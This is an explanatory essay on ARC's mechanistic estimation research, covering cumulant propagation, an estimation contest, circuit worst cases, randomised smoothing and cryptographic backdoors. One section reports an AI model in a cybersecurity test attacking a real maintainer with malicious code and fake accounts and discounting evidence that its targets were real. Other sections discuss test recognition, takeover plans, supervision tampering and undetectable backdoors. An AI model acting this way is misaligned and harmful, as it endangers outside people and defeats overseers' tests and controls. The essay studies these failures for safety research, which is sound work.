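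In a network of width n, meaning n units in each layer, one run takes on the order of n² operations, because each table of weights has n² entries. Averaging 1/ε² runs gives an error of about ε, so sampling takes on the order of n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches the same error with on the order of n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a mean squared error of order 1/n² or smaller. The researchers expect it to extend to other activation functions, and their experiments mostly use ReLU.

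Greater width n helps because each unit sums n weakly related terms, and the distribution of that sum gets closer to a bell curve as n grows. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ. Covariance propagation is the case K = 2, and takes roughly as much computation as 2n runs of the network. Doubling the width divides its mean squared error by four, but only halves that of sampling with 2n runs.

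Two different units in a wide random network usually have a small covariance, so a simple approximation works well for them. A unit's own variance is not small, and the same approximation leaves an error in it that does not shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these variances separately. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling because its error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

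The researchers tested the algorithm on networks up to 256 units wide and obtained the true averages from about 17 billion runs of each network. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and of 10 to 100 with four. The four-layer advantage held across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and in some cases the algorithm matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight layers, tracking fourth-order cumulants made the algorithm less efficient than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads inputs more evenly than random selection does, improved sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

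These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC reports that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware. They expect more engineering to solve this problem.

The algorithm's advantage was greatest for rare outputs. Wu and colleagues replaced the network's final ReLU with a test that returns 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was below 30% even for events 100 times rarer, with a probability of about two in a million. It still beat sampling and three other methods until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

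This result is encouraging, but the rare event was simple. Each value in a wide random network roughly follows a bell curve, so we can infer a lot about its extremes from its ordinary behaviour. A trained model's rare failures, however, could come from a mechanism that doesn't affect its ordinary outputs.

The algorithm's estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by repeatedly adjusting the smaller network's weights to lower the estimated difference between the two networks' outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the algorithm is reliable for random weights and training makes them less random.

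The eventual aim is to prevent failures that never appear in ordinary training. If a disaster happens on one input in a billion, a developer who trains on a million random inputs will probably never see it, so the model will not learn to avoid it. Training on an estimate that included the disaster's probability would still push the model away from it.

ARC has also worked on random problems outside neural networks whose answers are averages of products. In a 3-SAT problem, each condition has a form such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". If a condition has the value 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not, the average product of these values is the share of all possible assignments that satisfy every condition. Each condition holds for 7/8 of assignments, so the default estimate for two conditions is 7/8 × 7/8, or 76.6%. If the conditions share a variable, the true share is 78.1% when the variable appears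 the same way in both and 75% when one condition negates it. An estimator can start from the default and add corrections for such overlaps. Two other problems have a similar form. One is to find the share of space that lies on the chosen side of each of several random planes, where the product has one factor per plane. The other is to find the permanent, which is a sum of products of entries in a table of numbers.

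### A contest on deeper networks

Wu and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm's mean squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their experiments roughly match this. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to the third order (K = 3), going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply the error by 8³, or 512, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth.

To find better methods, ARC organised the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning competitions. Entrants write a program that reads the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average output of each unit in its last layer. They may use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC strongly predicted that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling.

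| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Budget, in runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | About 32,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | About 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | About 65,000 |

The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, and lower is better. The multiplier has a minimum so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little of the budget. Above that minimum, an ordinary sampler gets the same score however many runs it uses, because halving the runs halves the multiplier but doubles the mean squared error.

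The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), gives more detail, based on a survey of the entrants' own write-ups that he or she conducted with help from a language model. The survey covers only published methods, and most of the highest-scoring teams published nothing, but its account of how the main approaches performed on the public leaderboard is consistent.

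| Approach in Phase 1 | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁷) | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Learned cumulant propagation, no sampling | 150 | 19.5 |
| Cumulant propagation with a compressed fourth order, no sampling | 27 | 16.5 |
| Moment propagation with fitted corrections | 59 | 10.0 |
| Evenly spread inputs | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Sampling that skips inactive units | 2.2 | 1.6 |
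| Evenly spread inputs with a correction from the weights | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Undocumented leading entry | 0.4 | 0.2 |

One successful approach used the fact that doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, because they contain only multiplications by weights and ReLUs. An entrant can therefore average over the lengths of the inputs exactly and sample only their directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random directions with a fixed, very evenly spread set and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. The same directions work for every network, so choosing them does not involve reading the weights. Another participant proved that, for an idealised infinitely wide network, no other fixed set of up to 66,048 points, averaged with non-negative weights, could improve on such a design by more than about 0.02%.

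Other leading entries did use information about the particular network. Team SOX roughly calculated each unit's mean and spread to sort the units into three groups: almost always off, almost always on, and uncertain. Their program could skip the first group and treat the second as simple sums, which left more computation for the uncertain units.

Team Puffi used a mechanistic estimate for a layer partway through the network to correct the result from the evenly spread inputs. Suppose the inputs give an average activation of 0.52 at that layer, but the estimate from the weights is 0.50. The average from the inputs is probably 0.02 too high. If half of that excess usually reaches the output, the program subtracts 0.01 from its final answer. This correction reduced the team's mean squared error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks, though the mechanistic estimate could not replace sampling.

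None of the fully sampling-free entries in the table beat ordinary sampling. Pepper (2026), *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, trained a program on about half a million random networks to correct its own statistics. *Phase 1 write-up*, which aimed to stabilise the calculation over 32 layers, came closer to ordinary sampling's score by fitting corrections to the way errors build up.

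Write-ups collected in *A technique census of Phase 1* help explain why depth is so damaging. A small error in the estimated mean at one layer passes to the next at almost its full size, so errors accumulate. Units near the threshold where a ReLU switches on also tend to cross it together, more so in deeper layers, and statistics computed separately for each unit cannot capture this. The gain from ARC's third-order version fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to a factor of 1.3 at 32 layers. The fourth-order version ran out of memory at 32 layers, even with 122 gigabytes.

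Better estimates of the means and covariances would help only up to a point. When Pepper supplied the true means and covariances at every layer, the mean squared error fell to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, which was 4.7 times better than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. Unlike sampling, however, a calculation limited to means and covariances cannot use the rest of the budget to keep improving, even when those values are exact.

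Calculating from the weights works less well in deeper networks, but greater width partly offsets this. In a further experiment, jamesrahenry gave sampling and a calculation from the weights equal computation on networks of different shapes. The calculation did better than sampling up to some depth below 24 layers at width 64, and up to at least 48 layers at width 1,024. The two were about equal at the Phase 1 size, but that comparison allowed sampling only about 512 runs, while the contest allowed about 65,000.

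The leading entry in the table remains unexplained. Its mean squared error is about a fifth of the lowest error achieved with fixed point sets, and its author had not published the method when Phase 1 closed. It had been third until AIcrowd removed two entries whose errors were lower than any published technique could account for. Another participant disclosed a fault in the software that counts operations, which had let a program do about twice the work its budget allowed. Unexplained results near the top of the public leaderboard are therefore weak evidence about which techniques work. AIcrowd reruns each team's chosen program on new networks to award the Phase 2 prizes.

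For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, to give cumulant propagation a better chance. A simple entry described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) took three-quarters of its answer from covariance propagation and one-quarter from sampling, and did better than either method alone. By 10 September, an entry that tracked third-order cumulants and approximated the fourth was tenth out of 139, with a mean squared error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸, using only about a quarter of the budget. Ordinary sampling with the whole budget would have a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁶, nearly 50 times higher, according to a rough calculation that treats the networks as infinitely wide.

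The contest therefore supports ARC's claim that reading the weights can beat sampling on wide random networks, even with 16 layers. It does not show that mechanistic methods win in general, since the best published methods for narrow 32-layer networks all ran the network. Wu and colleagues leave open whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. The question is also open for narrow networks when the estimate must be extremely accurate.

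### Why trained networks are harder

Networks in Phase 2 have about 17 million weights, but ARC has struggled to explain trained networks with a few hundred. *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks, each with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that ARC's researchers and collaborators trained on algorithmic tasks. Some are transformers and others are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and use the same weights at every step.

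The largest of these models that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. The next largest it had spent substantial effort on had 432, and it had not managed to understand that one fully. *AlgZoo* mentions earlier attempts at full understanding, including the work on modular addition, but argues that the field is not close to achieving it for these models. ARC thinks interpretability researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

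The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The modular addition networks are much larger than anything in AlgZoo, but they use a neat algorithm that people could recognise. Random networks can be larger still, and an estimator does not need to find an algorithm in them because it can rely on thousands of small, unrelated effects mostly cancelling.

Training removes this advantage by selecting weights that work together. Suppose a trained unit responds only when three features occur together, and training has made this happen far more often than their separate frequencies suggest. The unit's average output then depends on a third-order relationship that would probably be negligible in a random network. Other important relationships might involve four or more units, and there are too many combinations to track them all.

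ARC hopes to solve this problem with advice that identifies which relationships matter. It compares its plan to a proof by induction. The starting case is a random network, because every network is random when training begins. The next step would be a method for updating good advice each time training changes the weights. If the method worked at every step, it would give good advice for the fully trained network.

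One version of the plan would describe the weights as a random draw from a distribution that contains all the structure training has added, so the estimator could treat whatever is left as random. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is practically impossible to reverse. A short description of the original weights would then be of little use, and the estimator would need a description of the scrambled weights.

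ARC conjectures that mechanistic methods with access to the record of training can match any kind of estimate, not only sampling. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a bold claim. If it is true, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play any games. Their results on random networks make such methods more plausible but do not test the conjecture on trained networks.

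A practical method would also have to handle realistic inputs. Cumulant propagation needs an input distribution with a suitable formula, and real users' requests don't have one. Wu and colleagues list extending their methods to distributions known only through examples as a separate open problem.

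## Adversarial inputs, backdoors and shifts in the input distribution

Comparisons between sampling and mechanistic estimates usually use an input distribution D chosen in advance. In practice, attackers choose inputs that make a model fail, users make requests nobody anticipated, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. An explanation or estimate can be accurate for D and badly wrong in these cases.

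### Circuits on their worst inputs

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines as an average over a particular input distribution. A circuit can do well on this average while missing a component that matters on rare inputs. Suppose one attention head matters on only one test input in 1,000, and leaving it out of the circuit causes an error of 10 on that input. The omission adds 0.01 to the average error, so a search for a small circuit will probably drop the head. If such inputs later make up half of the input distribution, the same omission adds 5. The error grows even though the network has not changed, because the circuit described only the network's behaviour on the original distribution.

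*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such omissions by examining the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. One circuit completes a sentence with the right name, as in the example about John and Mary. Another completes a range of years with a later year, and the third predicts the next parameter in the description of a Python function. For each task, the researchers paired 1,000 inputs with 1,000 others, which supplied replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. They measured the gap between the model and the circuit by KL divergence, which is 0 when both give every possible next token the same probability.

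| Circuit | Average divergence | Exceeded by 1% of pairs | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Right name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The name circuit's worst failures often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, plausibly because parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The dataset had only eight possible objects, so the circuit might do even worse on others. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs took their replacement activations from the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file", although the function it was completing had no such parameter. The year circuit did much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

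The test was harsher than earlier ones, which had kept the object and place the same in both members of a pair, but it didn't find the worst case because the researchers drew their inputs at random. They proved that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to set a 95% confidence limit on the divergence that 1% of inputs exceed. No similar calculation limits the divergence on inputs too rare to appear in the sample.

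A circuit's failure on a single input is weak evidence against it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a poor circuit can agree with the model on one input by chance, and that adding a connection can worsen the match on that input while improving the circuit overall. The romantic examples are more informative because they share a feature that researchers can look for in the rest of the model.

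Making a circuit more complete can also make it much larger. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) studied the name task in an ordinary language model and in one with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes. In the ordinary model, faithfulness levelled off after 85–90%, and closing the remaining gap took a much larger circuit. In the adversarially trained model, faithfulness kept rising steeply, so it reached the highest levels with smaller circuits than the ordinary model needed. Adversarial training might therefore make nearly complete circuits easier to find, although these scores are averages over 200 prompts.

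### Connections that suggest a function they don't have

An attribution graph explains a model's behaviour on one prompt. To predict its behaviour on every input, we would want to read the connections between its features directly from the weights, which are the same in every context. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) identify a central obstacle to this, which was also their main reason for studying attribution graphs. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap, so each feature affects the reading of unrelated ones. These overlaps create interference weights, which are connections between features that don't help the model and may harm it.

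In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) demonstrated interference weights in a one-layer transformer that Anthropic trained on ordinary text. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but represents them with only 256 numbers at each position. They multiplied the weight matrices along each path through the model to find how strongly each token or feature promotes every other feature and output.

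The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last input token is "IN", and its strongest direct connection promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection always makes the prediction slightly worse, but other paths outweigh it. Someone who read only the weights might invent an explanation for the connection.

Turner and colleagues use two measures to identify such connections. "Effectiveness" is how much a connection changes the model's output probabilities, and "helpfulness" is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The connection to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking the connections by effectiveness instead of raw strength raised "E" to second place.

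Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 but did not make the model readable. Writing out every connection turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. Almost half of the connections in a random sample had positive average helpfulness, which suggests that tens of millions would remain to interpret in a one-layer model. The researchers suspect that a different choice of features would leave far fewer to interpret.

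Both measures are averages over the training text, so the label "interference" applies only to that distribution. A connection that other paths outweigh on ordinary text could determine the output on unusual text that doesn't activate those paths. Omitting the connection gives a clearer explanation of the model's usual behaviour but could hide a weakness that an attacker might find. The study does not establish how often this happens.

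### A worst-case guarantee from samples

Sampling can provide a worst-case guarantee if the tester controls the noise. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a more stable one. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in each copy, runs the original classifier on the noisy copies and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the original classifier answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies of a picture, and an attacker then changes the picture. If the change is small, the noisy copies of the two pictures largely overlap, so "cat" can't suddenly become rare. In the worst case, every copy with another answer lies on the far side of a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. After a move of distance r, the share of "cat" answers is still at least

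Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. "Cat" remains the majority answer as long as this exceeds one half, which is true for every r below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. A move of 1 could reduce the share of "cat" answers to 63%, and a move of 1.16 could reduce it to 50%. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives a more general formula that also uses the probability of the second most common answer. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) notes that this probability can't exceed 1 − p, and substituting that limit gives the simpler formula.

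The tester has to estimate p from samples. If every noisy copy gets the same answer, the calculation behind the rule of three applies.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | 95% lower bound on p | Guaranteed radius with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 3,000 | 0.999 | 1.55 |
| 3 million | 0.999999 | 2.38 |
| 3 billion | 0.999999999 | 3.00 |

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) presents a guarantee that doesn't require understanding the network. It treats this as an advantage, since reasoning in any sophisticated way about a large network's decision boundaries seems computationally infeasible. However, the guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, and the original classifier may still fail on a tiny change. It also covers only one image at a time.

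The radius is small compared with many changes that people consider minor. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each lies between 0 and 1, changing all of them by 0.003 moves the picture by 1.16. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 moves it by about 39, although people can still recognise a cat in it.

The guarantee does not extend to changes of meaning because it depends on the distance between inputs, which doesn't track meaning. Adding "not" to a request can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Angell and colleagues found that a harmless-looking paraphrase can also make a harmful answer far more likely. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how other kinds of noise can cover regions of other shapes. But to cover every rewording of a request, a tester would need a random process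 that generated rewordings, and would have to know how much its outputs for any two versions overlapped. Nobody knows how to write such a process for ordinary language.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model can recognise tests, its failure rate in testing may be a poor guide to its failure rate in use. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines a cybersecurity test from July 2026 in which the models had access to the real internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, a real person unconnected to the test. AISI found no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations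 in 9 of 43 runs.

AISI's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes replays of the incident in a simulation with no internet access. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and outside the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. A test based on the model's answers would therefore have given a very misleading forecast of its actions.

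The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, several times each, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

The low rates for the newer Claude models could reflect better alignment or better recognition of tests. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models mentioned one much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from each cause. GPT-5.5's rate was zero, but when it held back, its reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

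A model's failure rate can be much higher in use than in testing. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of test runs as tests and never fails in those, but fails in 20% of the runs it classifies as real use. Its failure rate is 1% in testing and, if it never misclassifies real use as a test, 20% in use. A million test runs would measure the 1% rate to within about 0.02 percentage points but would not reveal the 20% rate.

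Testers could exclude runs in which the model recognises the test, but they would have to know which runs those are. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, far more often than it had mentioned one in its written reasoning. The question may have suggested the answer, so the true rate of recognition is unclear. Evidence from inside the model can help, as it did in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

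Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave better if it believed that real people could suffer. But models also mistake real people for simulated ones. Mythos 5 often cited the project's instruction file for Claude as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such files. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model continue its task. They recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

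### Estimating a failure that nobody has triggered

Reading the weights can reveal a possible failure that no test has produced. Suppose a unit takes 10,000 signals, each +1 or −1, multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. The model fails if the total exceeds 50. With random signals, the total has a standard deviation of 1, and a billion runs would probably never exceed 7. Anyone who reads the weights can see that the total reaches 100 when every signal has the same sign as its weight. An attacker who can choose the signals can therefore cause the failure, although its probability under random signals is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰.

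It may be impossible to find the input that makes a deep network fail. ARC hopes a mechanistic estimator could still assign a suitable probability to the failure, as in Wu and Hilton's example of a model that computes a cryptographic function.

Even an accurate estimate would not reveal the danger in Hilton's model that misbehaves from 2032 if D contains only today's documents. Someone would have to think of widening D to include later years, but a mechanistic estimator could then have an advantage. If it had advice that identified the year check, it could work out what happens when the check returns the other result, without anyone having to write convincing documents from 2032.

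Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to remove the need to think of the right variation. The idea is to explain why a model behaves well in training, then flag any later output that the explanation does not cover. In the interview with Filan, Mark Xu discusses a model that is trained until day 40 and plans to behave well until day 50, then take over. A full explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that its check for day 50 always comes back negative. On day 50 the check comes back positive, so the detector flags the output, even if nobody can tell that it is harmful.

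Xu hopes the same method would catch a model that tampers with its own supervision. For example, a model that has always produced reassuring camera footage by keeping people safe might start hacking the cameras instead. The reason for the reassuring footage would then have changed, even though the footage looked the same.

It is hard to avoid flagging harmless novelty. A model trained before 2024 has never seen that year in a date, so a detector might flag every document from 2024. Xu thinks false alarms are manageable if the input distribution D stays the same. After a million clean examples, something new should turn up only about once in a million inputs, so the developer can flag it without raising many false alarms. If D shifts, new things can turn up frequently.

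Xu answers that a model can apply familiar reasoning to unfamiliar inputs. A model that has learned to add should not trigger an alarm when it uses the same method to add larger numbers than before. Filan objects that whether the method is the same depends on how abstractly we describe it. A person who learns chess after other board games reasons in the same way at a high level and in a new way at a lower one. At a high enough level, a model that always waits until it can take over also does the same thing on day 50 as on every other day.

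Nobody has worked out how to define the right level. In ARC's June 2026 overview, Michael Winer writes that nobody has turned the hope into a "mathematically well-defined conjecture" or provided serious evidence for it. He adds that he can't begin to say how the method would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can explain it in detail. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it studies why models get a low loss.

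### Backdoors that finished weights do not reveal

Cryptography limits what anyone can learn from a finished model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no test with a realistic amount of computation can reliably distinguish a model that has it from one without a backdoor.

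The more general result applies to people who can run the model but not read its weights. A dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any model by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would amount to forging a signature, so sampling, red-teaming and automated searches would all fail. Someone who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

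The other result applies even when people can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data, but only for particular algorithms that learn from random features. These algorithms use a random calculation to turn each input into a list of numbers, and learn only how to combine those numbers. The developer can use the prescribed algorithm and data and still plant the backdoor, by tampering only with the random numbers used in that calculation. Nobody has shown that this works with the methods developers use to train large language models, but the result proves that access to the weights does not always make a backdoor detectable.

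Obfuscation suggests a broader limit. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of two equally long programs with identical behaviour it came from. This property, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is weaker than hiding everything except the program's inputs and outputs, which is how Winer describes it and which researchers have proved impossible for some programs. It is still a serious obstacle, because two programs can behave identically and work in very different ways. Winer argues that if someone obfuscated a model's weights like this, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. The same limit would apply to a person looking for a circuit and to an algorithm looking for advice or a short proof.

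*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) examines the limits of defending against backdoors. In its setup, the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker cannot pick an especially convenient one. If the defender has unlimited computation, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it. With realistic limits on computation, defence is easier than learning for some classes, but impossible for any class rich enough to support obfuscation. Large networks can carry out very general computations, which gives reason to doubt that any defence could work for every possible setting of their weights.

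These results do not show that ordinary training hides anything in this way. Researchers have read mechanisms from networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, where nobody had used cryptography to hide them. Defenders may also be able to remove a backdoor that they can't detect, which is the subject of *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025). But a method meant to guarantee safety in the worst case can't assume that the weights are readable.

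### The argument for watching training

ARC replies that it plans to follow training and record new structure as advice. According to Winer, this advice would include every fact and rule of thumb the model learns, so the estimator could use them too. Suppose the model learns that a certain compound improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer, and people don't know this. The estimator could use the same fact to identify a proposal to sell the compound as dangerous. Winer thinks it would be completely infeasible to extract every such fact from a finished model, but probably possible to record them all as the model learns them.

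Research on modular addition provides a small precedent, since Nanda and colleagues could follow the correct algorithm as it formed. However, they already knew which algorithm to look for, and nobody was trying to hide it. ARC would need to recognise structures that no person has described.

Goldwasser and colleagues' result about random features also limits what an observer can detect by watching training. The observer would see the right algorithm running on the right data, because the attacker would tamper only with the choice of random numbers. ARC's train-and-explain principle covers only average accuracy over random seeds, so it may not apply to a single bad seed chosen by an attacker. The observer would therefore have to make sure that the seed was chosen at random.

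This is a smaller problem for deceptive alignment, which would arise without anyone tampering with the seed. A developer who trains a model can choose the seed honestly and record every step. A company that downloads finished weights can do neither, so it can't use this reply to the cryptographic limits.

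## Do good explanations exist, and can they be found?

ARC's plan to record a network's structure during training can work only if that structure explains the network's behaviour and recording it takes a feasible amount of computation. Every alternative to sampling depends on some version of these conditions. A trained network's behaviour must have an explanation short enough to use, and finding it must take little more computation than training the network did. A short explanation could exist but take too much computation to find, just as someone without the password to an encrypted file may never find it, even if it is short.

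Circuit researchers and advocates of compact proofs must assume more than ARC does about which explanations exist. Circuit researchers need explanations that a person can read, and advocates of compact proofs need explanations that yield a proof covering every case. ARC needs only explanations that let an algorithm make good estimates. If those don't exist, complete explanations of the stricter kinds probably don't either.

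### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's belief that explanations exist comes from mathematics. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, asked why mathematicians are often confident of statements that nobody has proved. His no-coincidence principle is that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of ARC discusses the example of the unproved claim that every digit appears equally often in π. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, there would be 110,000 of them. Random digits would include about 100,000, with a standard deviation of 300, so the excess would be 33 standard deviations. Mathematicians would be sure that something was causing it. They see no sign of such a cause, so they expect the digits to be balanced.

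The reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. Odd primes leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and up to any given number there are usually slightly more with remainder 3. Below 100, there are 13 with remainder 3 and 11 with remainder 1. Heuristically, the two remainders should balance when the squares of primes are counted along with the primes. The squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, so more of the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3. When Neyman wrote, mathematicians could prove this bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

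The principle is also different from induction. If 3s kept making up 11% of the digits of π for no reason, an inductive prediction from the first million digits would be right, but the principle would be false.

David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, published a series of posts in 2025 about the obstacles in ARC's agenda. He reports that his colleagues looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and could almost always find a simple heuristic reason for them to be true. The main exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every n divisible by 4, there is an n-by-n table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their columns. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple reason why it should be. Matolcsi considers it awkward for an alignment plan to depend on the conjecture being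 false or having a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

### A version for circuits

Testing Gowers's principle requires defining "outrageous" and "reason". Neyman therefore proposes a precise version for reversible circuits, whose gates never turn two different inputs into the same output. A reversible circuit on 3n bits permutes the 2³ⁿ possible strings. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

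If n is 20, about 1.1 trillion of the 60-bit inputs end in 20 zeros. In a random shuffle, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million should do so. The probability that none does is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), which is less than 1 in 10 to the power 455,000. Neyman suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, with three bits entering each gate. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10 to the power 70,000 such circuits, so not even one of them should have property P by chance.

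Some circuits do have the property, and for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns 20 final zeros into 20 final ones. Neyman's conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that a short message could point out. More precisely, there is a fast algorithm V that receives a circuit and a message π and meets two conditions:

- If the circuit has property P, some message of reasonable length makes V accept. "Reasonable" means no longer than a fixed power of the circuit's size.
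- For 99% of random circuits, no message makes V accept.

V may accept some circuits that lack property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and shuffles the other 2n at random. Only 2ⁿ different cases matter, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of violating P, so the circuit has P about 37% of the time. V must accept every circuit with P, so it must accept this kind of structure as a possible reason for a circuit to have P.

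This tolerance makes the conjecture much weaker. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC replies that V only has to detect that a circuit is not typical. For example, V could accept any circuit with an unusual mix of gates, since 99% of random circuits have a normal mix.

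### Attempts to test the conjecture

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast algorithm V either misses a circuit with property P or accepts too many random circuits. A list of counterexamples with proofs would not be enough, because a single argument proving that every circuit on the list had property P could itself serve as the message. A refutation would have to show that each V misses some circuit with property P, without proving that any particular family of circuits has the property. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

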